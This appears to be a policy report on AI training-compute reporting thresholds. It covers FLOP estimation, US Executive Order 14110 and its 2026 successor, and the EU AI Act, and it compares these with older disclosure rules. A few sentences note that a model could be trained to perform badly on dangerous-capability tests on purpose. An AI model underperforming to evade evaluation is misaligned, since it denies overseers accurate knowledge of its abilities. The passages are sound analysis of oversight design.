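# Do Compute Reporting Thresholds for AI Work? Evidence from AI, Environmental and Financial Disclosure Rules

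## Training compute, reporting thresholds and what counts as success

Several governments require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models to notify an authority or publish safety information once training a model takes more than a set amount of computation. This amount is a reporting threshold, or trigger, which is the value of a measured quantity above which a duty to report or publish begins. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California law, SB 53, uses the same number. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. Many older laws also use reporting thresholds. A factory in the United States reports its toxic releases once it handles enough of a listed chemical, and a bank reports a cash transaction once the sum is large enough. In each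 case lawmakers care about a harm that they cannot easily measure, so they measure a proxy instead. Whether this works depends on how closely the proxy follows the harm and on what firms do once they know the threshold.

### Counting the operations

The AI models these laws cover are very large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs text or other data through the model, measures the error in the model's predictions and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures a chip's speed. Heim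 and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip with a speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

The developer of a language model can estimate the total before training starts:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explain that the six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

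Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because its developer published the inputs. According to the Llama Team at Meta (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU threshold, so European law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", but it is only a little over a third of the American threshold and triggers no requirements under it. The shortcut is also fairly accurate. Erben and colleagues compared it with a longer calculation that allows for the extra computation on long texts and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

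Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, and Erben and colleagues both count only these active parameters. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion per token therefore counts as a 50-billion-parameter model.

The other way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method and tolerates an error of 30%. This margin matters near the 10^25 threshold, because a developer who reports 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04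 × 10^25.

Definitions of training compute also differ in which stages they count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on bulk data. Later stages such as fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute when they wrote, and developers repeat them so often that recounting each time would be a burden. The EU's definition includes everything meant to enhance the model before release. The choice made little difference in 2024 but matters more now. Erben and colleagues put the later stages at about 20% of the compute budget of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

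### Compute as a first filter

The first argument for using compute is that it is linked to capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of its prediction error. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law and AI also point to practical advantages. A developer has to book its chips well in advance, so before training ends, and usually before it begins, it knows roughly how much compute a model will use. The calculation costs almost nothing. Outsiders can check it, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and could confirm a total without seeing code or data. A compute threshold also leaves out most universities and small firms without any special exemption, because large training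 runs are expensive. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

The obvious alternative to a compute trigger is to test models directly for dangerous abilities. The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers can do this reliably only once the model exists, that different tests of the same ability give different results, and that it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test. Evading a compute trigger by using less compute is supposed to reduce the danger, because for a given training method, less compute produces a weaker and therefore less dangerous model.

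That argument holds only while methods don't improve. Heim and Koessler grant that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but they describe this as "natural progress" and expect it to be gradual. Even gradual progress is a problem for regulators, because it still allows capable models to be trained with less compute than the threshold, as has already happened. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

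Even in 2024, advocates of compute triggers did not claim that the triggers were very precise. Heim and Koessler point out that compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They conclude that a compute threshold should be used to select models for scrutiny, not to decide which models are safe or which safeguards they need. The Institute for Law and AI likewise calls it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler also argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the resulting duty should be. By that standard, a compute trigger can justify a duty to notify or run tests, but not a ban on release.

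Decisions that serious need a different kind of threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish compute thresholds from capability thresholds and risk thresholds. Compute is easier to measure than capability or risk, but it is the least directly related to harm. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that requires the developer to add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable likelihood of harm of a given severity. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for a decision, but think estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable for that. They advise companies to use risk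 thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

### Where the number comes from

Regulators can set a threshold by looking at existing models. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier, the most capable models of the day, between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold above the frontier, like the American one, covers only models whose abilities nobody has yet seen, and burdens almost nobody at first. The EU's threshold sat at the frontier, a position that lets a government check what companies say about models already in use. A threshold below the frontier would add a margin of safety but produce many reports about harmless models. None of these positions is stable, because the frontier moves relative to any number fixed in a statute.

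A regulator can instead set its threshold according to how many models or firms it can handle. Erben and colleagues suggest targeting the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which suggests how hard it is to plan a regulator's office around a fixed threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also concludes that a regulator with a compute threshold must either handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

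The compute threshold should rise as developers spend more if the aim is a manageable list of leading models, but fall as methods improve if the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of ability. If the law does not say which aim it has, the regulator cannot tell whether the threshold is out of date.

A more principled method is to weigh costs against benefits. The regulator lowers the threshold until the next batch of reports would cost more than the information is worth. Nobody has the figures to do this for AI, because nobody knows how risk varies with compute. Legislators have used cost more simply. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. An amendment had added the cost condition.

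Some thresholds are simply the numbers negotiators could agree on. This is hard to document because the parties seldom publish their reasoning, but round numbers are a hint. Washington and Brussels both chose exact powers of ten, and a serious calculation of risk would be unlikely to produce one in both places.

Any reporting threshold involves a tradeoff between missing cases that should be reported and requiring needless reports. Suppose, for illustration, that developers train 100 models in a year and ten are dangerous.

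| Trigger (operations) | Models caught | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 10^25 | 20 | 7 | 3 | 13 |
| 10^24 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Lowering the trigger from 10^26 to 10^25 operations catches four more dangerous models but adds eleven needless reports, fewer than three for each model caught. Lowering it again to 10^24 catches another three but adds 77 needless reports, or about 26 for each. The lowest trigger is best if missing a dangerous model is a hundred times as bad as a needless report, but 10^25 is best if it is ten times as bad. If better methods let developers build two of the three largest dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, an unchanged 10^26 trigger would catch one dangerous model in ten instead of three.

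### Four tests and four responses

The table compares coverage, the share of dangerous cases that a threshold catches, with the harmless cases it also catches. The 10^25 threshold catches 70% of the dangerous models, and 65% of the models it catches are harmless. Coverage depends on the threshold and the proxy, so one could calculate it, given the data, before any firm had reacted to the law.

Compliance is the share of firms required to file that do so truthfully and on time. It is often hard to measure because firms that should have filed but didn't do not appear in the register.

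A real effect is a change in what a firm does, rather than in what it reports, compared with what it would have done without the rule. For an AI developer, this might mean more safety testing, tighter security or a later release. The last test is whether the rule reduces harm, such as poisonings, frauds or cyberattacks.

A rule can pass one of these tests and fail the next. If every developer describes, on time, the testing it was already doing, compliance is perfect but the rule has no real effect. It might still reduce harm if an official reads the reports and acts on them. Heim and Koessler give compute thresholds two main functions, to let regulators see the risks and to make companies invest in understanding them. Only the second requires a company to change its conduct. The lack of a real effect therefore counts against a reporting law but is not conclusive, and an evaluation also has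 to check who used the reports.

Firms can respond to a reporting threshold in four ways. For example, a laboratory may plan a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations when the threshold is 10^26. It can report and change, by filing its notice and running tests it would otherwise have skipped. It can report only, and carry on as before. It can stay below, by cutting the run to 0.95 × 10^26. Or it can misreport, which includes not reporting at all.

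Staying below the threshold is the hardest of these to judge. If the laboratory ends up with a weaker model, the threshold has reduced risk without producing a report. If it makes up the difference with better data, the risk is unchanged but the regulator no longer learns of it. The laboratory may also be able to move work into a form that the law doesn't count. For instance, when developers use a "parent" model to teach another model, a technique called distillation, the European Commission does not require them to include the compute that trained the parent. Erben and colleagues warn that every such definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply with the rule but defeat its purpose.

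They suggest that a regulator could detect misreporting by requiring both the formula estimate and the hardware estimate and checking whether they agree, asking cloud companies for their records, protecting whistleblowers, and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. The last check has become less reliable because good methods can now replace so much compute that an efficient laboratory and a dishonest one may look much the same from outside.

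### Telling the responses apart

Filed reports alone do not show which of the four responses produced them. Economists have three research designs that can help, but all three need many regulated parties, and only a few companies train models anywhere near the AI thresholds. The designs can be applied more readily to the older regimes, which cover far more firms and transactions.

Bunching analysis looks for firms that stay below a reporting threshold or misreport to appear below it. Suppose a law makes factories report once they use 100 tonnes of a solvent a year. Without the law, the number of factories at each level of use should change smoothly, so a researcher fits a curve to the levels well away from 100 tonnes and uses it to estimate how many factories to expect near the threshold. If the curve predicts 50 factories between 90 and 100 tonnes and 48 between 100 and 110, but the actual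 counts are 80 and 18, there are 30 more factories than expected just below the threshold and 30 fewer just above it. The counts alone cannot show whether factories cut their use or underreported it. The researcher needs an independent measure to tell, such as the solvent suppliers' sales records. If sales to those factories fell as well, the cut was real. Looking at the same range before the law existed also helps, since people like round numbers and some factories may have recorded 99 tonnes for other reasons.

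Comparing firms just above and just below a cutoff, a method economists call regression discontinuity, can show whether reporting changes what firms do. If the cutoff is 100 tonnes, a factory that uses 102 tonnes is probably much like one that uses 98, except that it has to report. If accident rates drop abruptly at the cutoff, reporting is the likely cause, and if there is no abrupt change, the factories are reporting without changing anything else. The accident figures must come from a source that covers both groups, because factories below the cutoff don't file reports. A careful study first checks for bunching just below the cutoff, because if the factories with the most to hide have moved to 98 tonnes, the two groups are no longer alike. The result also applies only near the cutoff, so it is weak evidence about a factory that uses 10,000 tonnes, which may be the one that matters most.

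Before-and-after comparison with a control group (difference-in-differences) can estimate the law's effect on those larger firms. The researcher compares the change in factories that became subject to the law with the change in similar factories that did not, perhaps because they are in another state. If accidents fell from 100 to 80 a year among the reporting factories and from 100 to 90 among the rest, the estimated effect of the law is a fall of 10, not 20. This assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the law, which researchers can partly check by comparing their trends before it. The design can also measure harm directly if hospitals or air monitors supply the data. It is weakest when the only figures are those that firms report about themselves. Often there are then no figures from before the law, and a later fall may mean that factories became cleaner or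 only that firms reported more favourable figures.

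## US federal reporting under Executive Order 14110 and what followed

The United States was the first country to require reports based on training compute, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting them. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) contains three triggers:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
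- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second and links of over 100 gigabits a second between its machines

Biological models are usually far smaller than leading language models, so the general trigger would not have covered them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a run of 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $104 million, including an allowance for bugs and failed runs. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^23 operations cost about $100,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

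The cluster trigger applied to hardware regardless of its planned use. At the chip speed Clark assumes, a cluster of about 50,000 H100s would have met the trigger. It could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of that speed. Commerce would therefore have known who could train a covered model, even if nobody had announced one.

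### Why 10^26

The order does not explain why it set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and Commerce gave no reason when it later proposed to keep that number. No publicly known model had reached the threshold when Biden signed the order, and in September 2024 Commerce still judged that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, the approximate cost of reaching the European threshold.

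The order could require reports even if no existing model met its compute threshold, because it also covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a qualifying model. A company planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations had to report before it had a model to release.

Biden's officials also intended the three thresholds to be temporary. The order instructed the Commerce Department to write its own technical conditions and update them regularly, and the thresholds applied only until the department had written those conditions.

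### Reporting under a defence law

Companies reported to Commerce, which assigned the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also administers export controls. They had to describe current and planned training and how they protected it from sabotage or intrusion. They also had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the trained values of its parameters) and how they guarded the weights, since a thief could use them to run the model. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what they had done in response. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and capacity.

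The duty to share test results was weaker than it looks. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the red-teaming guidance the order called for, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. A company that had run no biological tests could report no biological results without breaking a rule. The reporting section also gave no power to delay a training run or a release. If the duty changed conduct at all, it was probably because companies would have been embarrassed to send a national security agency an empty answer.

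Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Cold War-era Defense Production Act. The Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce therefore treated AI reporting as an industrial survey. In a 2024 Federal Register notice, it argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were adopting AI models, so the government needed to know which models were available, whether they were reliable and secure, and what an adversary could do with them.

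The law firm Morrison Foerster observed in *The AI Executive Order* that executive orders normally direct officials, but this one also placed obligations on private companies. The Mercatus Center pointed out that concerns about discrimination and job losses had helped to drive the order, and those have little to do with military supply. The reporting section was closer to the purpose of the Defense Production Act because its questions covered weapons, cyberattacks and theft. Relying on the Act meant that the information companies supplied was confidential and that the next president could end the programme without asking Congress.

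### The proposal for quarterly reports

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop qualifying models. In September it proposed to replace this single survey with regular filings. Every quarter, a company would email the Bureau if it had done a qualifying training run, acquired a qualifying cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The Bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last qualifying activity, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

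The proposal also altered the triggers:

| Subject | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters | 10^20 operations a second, links over 100 gigabits a second, one data centre | More than 10^20 operations a second, links over 300 gigabits a second, no single-site condition |

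The change from "model" to "training run" could have exempted some models from reporting. Commerce's draft defined training broadly enough to include later stages such as fine-tuning, but it did not say whether separate runs on the same model would be added together. A model that used 0.9 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 0.2 × 10^26 for a later stage would exceed the order's threshold, but neither run would exceed the draft's if each were counted separately.

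The proposal also did not cover foreign developers, since it applied only to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to people located in the United States. The order had separately instructed Commerce to propose that American cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. That rule would have covered a foreign laboratory that rented chips from those companies, but not one that trained on its own chips.

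Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which even at $300 an hour would have cost a company about $100,000 a year, or a thousandth of the price Clark gave for a single run of 10^26 operations. The paperwork alone was not a good reason to train a smaller model. A company might still have stayed below the thresholds because it feared leaks or expected stricter rules to follow for companies that reported.

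The comment period on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the quarterly reports never began. The order's compute threshold remains in state law because California and other states copied it.

### What the reports changed

Commerce's notice confirms that the January 2024 survey collected information, so at least some companies answered, but it does not name them, count them or describe their answers. The estimate of "between zero and 15" companies is too broad to help, although Commerce published it almost eight months after sending the survey. The Bureau may not have known the true figure, or it may have considered even that confidential.

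Some of this secrecy was justified. A list of data centres and the defences around their model weights would help a thief, and companies are more likely to be frank about a dangerous test result if their competitors won't read it. The Defense Production Act also forbids officials to disclose such information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence.

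The secrecy leaves outsiders almost nothing to evaluate. They cannot compare the number of companies that reported with the number that should have, and they do not know what any of those companies had planned before the survey arrived. Neither the order nor the notice identifies a developer that ran an extra test, improved its security or postponed a training run because of the reporting duty. Companies may still have made such changes, and officials may have asked for them, without leaving a public record. Commerce could have published totals, such as how many companies it surveyed and how many had tested for biological risks, without exposing any company's secrets.

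Even full access to the files might not settle the question. The order was in force for less than fifteen months and applied to a handful of companies, too few for a statistical comparison. It also overlapped with other arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. If either company tested more carefully in 2024, the reason could equally be its agreement with NIST or the survey.

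### The voluntary framework of June 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets no compute threshold. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

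This is a capability threshold, so a developer cannot avoid it by training more efficiently. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, calls the benchmark a "sturdier foundation for model review" than Biden's order. Keeping the test classified also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail it on purpose. But the test covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The government also gets less warning than under the 2024 proposal, under which it would have learned of a training run up to six months ahead.

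The larger weakness is that submission is voluntary, so a company can decline to submit a model it does not want designated. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline or if the criteria are too narrow.

The administration has not published the framework, so it is unknown whether compute plays any part in practice, perhaps as a first filter for deciding which models to test. Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, lists the choice of covered models among the matters still unexplained. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government replied on 30 October that all 60 pages it had found were exempt from disclosure, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July.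 The public may also have lost a way to check the government's judgement of particular models. Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relays a report that officials told the Commerce Department's AI evaluators to stop publishing their findings.

Release practice, by contrast, has visibly changed. The Center for American Progress describes the sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been planning an open launch. The administration reportedly approved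 a broad release on 8 July. OpenAI had complied under protest, and Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing* quotes the company's view that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

OpenAI publicly attributed its delay to a government request, and evidence of this kind is missing for the 2023 order. Critics on the left and right conclude that the system is voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls it de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

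However, the framework can hardly have caused these changes, because its text is dated 31 July, more than three weeks after OpenAI received approval for the broad release. The government had used export controls with Anthropic and a direct request with OpenAI, and neither required a published threshold. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, which probably made the request hard to refuse.

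## The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's threshold carries heavier duties than the American one did. Under Biden's order, a company that passed 10^26 operations had to answer questions. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose model passes 10^25 must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, test the model, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The duties apply to any "provider", the Act's term for whoever puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

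### From presumption to duty

Article 51 of the Act puts general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, in a stricter category, "with systemic risk", if they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these capabilities before a model exists, so the Act uses training compute as evidence of them, not as the legal test itself. Once training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has them, and a provider that disagrees has to show otherwise.

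Under Article 52, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate the total number of training operations before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin then, so the provider can end up notifying the Commission before the model exists. If it is lower, the provider has to keep counting, even after release, because later training can raise the total above the threshold. The notice gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider calculated it.

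Such an early notice contains little information about risk. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know for certain that a model will cross the threshold only one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, when there is nothing to test. They propose a short notice at that point, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final.

A provider can argue in its notice that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The provider has the burden of proof and must use benchmark results (scores on standard tests), or forecasts of them, to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, so a model that could help someone build a weapon is still classified as posing systemic risk even if filters block the answers. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees,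 the duties end, but the provider has to notify it again if the facts change substantially.

This right becomes more important as AI advances, because the European Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been near the frontier in 2023, but its developer could now argue strongly that it is far behind. The exemption can therefore correct for an outdated threshold, but only one model at a time, and each refusal requires a draft decision, a hearing and written reasons.

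The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include a model's size, its benchmark results and how widely people use it across the EU, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a wide reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

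Designation has to cover models that the duty to notify misses. The text of Article 52, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, applies that duty to any model that meets the condition of high-impact capabilities. In its guidelines, the Commission reads the article more narrowly: until it adopts other indicators, only the compute threshold and a related rule on modified models trigger a notice. A laboratory that reached the frontier with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore owe all the safety duties, because its model has the capabilities that Article 51 describes, but would not have to tell the Commission about it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a judge could read the article differently.

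The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. This makes the European threshold easier to correct than one that only a legislature can amend, but the Commission had not used the power when it issued its guidelines in July 2025.

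### Smaller models and modified models

A much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters, and the Commission translated this into compute by looking at eight models of roughly that size, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the draft guidelines had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that the smallest models in its original sample were non-commercial research projects, which it did not think the Act should cover.

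The lower figure is only indicative. To count as general-purpose, a model must also generate language, or turn text into images or video, and be able to do many different tasks. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the lower figure but is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

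The Commission regards a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new model does too, and the company has to notify the Commission. Orrick notes that the one-third rule applies only to other companies. Any change the original developer makes to its own model, however extensive, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

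For large models, the relative limit can exceed the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. Another company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without meeting the Commission's criterion for a new provider. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute, and that model poses systemic risk, the limit is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission expects few modifications to reach either limit at present and describes the rule as forward-looking.

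### What counts as training compute

The Act names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that count towards the total. It leaves the details to the Commission, whose guidelines differ in places from the advice that Erben and colleagues gave its Joint Research Centre.

The main disagreement is over whether to count the computation used to produce synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. Erben and colleagues would leave it out because a synthetic dataset can train many models, much like a collection of human writing, and an auditor cannot easily tell which model wrote it. But they acknowledge that the Act itself lists synthetic data. The Commission counts the computation unless the data is publicly accessible. It also counts discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count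 all 100. Industry objected that developers cannot trace which parts of a synthetic dataset end up in the final training mixture.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from the results, raises a similar question about whether to count the attempts or only the updates to the model's parameters that follow. The attempts can take far more compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, about 540 times as many as the 10^11 or so needed to train on it. They would count both, because the moves were useful only for training that model at that stage. The Commission's general rule, to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, leads to the same answer.

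Developers also train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers. The Commission does not count the compute used to train them. Erben and colleagues also exclude the compute used to train a finished reward model, but would count the compute used to run it during the main model's training. Neither counts exploratory experiments, on the reasoning that they informed the developers without training the final model. The Commission also excludes safety testing, so developers have no reason to cut it to stay below the threshold.

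A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a company trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens. The company's older, 400-billion-parameter model generated 2 trillion tokens, and the company included the best half-trillion in the 9 trillion. The new model then generates a trillion tokens of attempts at various tasks, and the company trains it on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. The amounts in the last two rows of the table are assumed.

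| Activity | FLOP | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.1 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Reinforcement learning: attempts | 0.3 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 0.9 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Writing the private synthetic text | 1.6 × 10^24 | counted | left out |
| Training a reward model | 0.3 × 10^24 | left out | left out |
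| Abandoned experiments | 3.0 × 10^24 | left out | left out |
| **Total counted** | | **10.9 × 10^24** | **9.3 × 10^24** |

The total is 1.09 × 10^25 under the Commission's rules, so the company has to notify, but it would not have to under Erben and colleagues' rules. The total would also stay below the threshold, at 9.7 × 10^24, if the company had to count only the synthetic text it kept. Counting everything in the table would give 1.42 × 10^25.

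The company could also publish its synthetic dataset. That would remove 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP from the Commission's count and bring the model below the threshold without making it less capable.

### How many models are above the threshold

When negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, the Commission named only OpenAI's GPT-4 and, probably, Google's Gemini as models above the threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, about a fifteenfold increase in eighteen months. The Act contains no forecast or target for this number, so this compares the count with the models that existed when the Act was settled. But Erben and colleagues infer that legislators chose the threshold to capture the most advanced models then available, and by June 2025 the models above it were no longer only the most advanced.

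This was predictable from the trend in training compute. The compute of the largest training runs was growing 4.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). At that rate, the largest runs exceed a threshold set at the frontier by a factor of ten after a year and a half. xAI's Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP, came out in February 2025, fourteen months after the negotiators had finished.

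The current total must be higher than in June 2025, but an exact figure would require guessing the compute of models whose developers no longer disclose it. Epoch AI also counts only publicly known models. It defines a model much as the Commission does, treating a large pre-training run and the developer's later work on the result as one model. For example, it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 from V3.

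Providers do not yet have to comply for every model above the threshold. They have until 2 August 2027 for any model that was on the European market before August 2025, which includes every model on Epoch AI's June list that they had released in the EU. The lower category is far larger. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train.

### What providers have done

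Providers' best-documented response is to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that details how they can meet their duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

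Signatures are weak evidence that the code changed what companies do. Several of these companies had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, and a company whose practices already match a code has little to change when it signs. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the code, and that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. This suggests that some practices changed, but the Commission does not identify a test, safeguard or delay that resulted.

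Even less is public about notifications. The Commission confirms that it has received information from providers but does not name those that notified it or say how many did, so outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate. The AI Office seems to have a working list of providers it believes have models with systemic risk, because it asked them additional questions when it sent its first formal questions in August 2026. It could have compiled that list from notifications, the Code's signatories or its own research.

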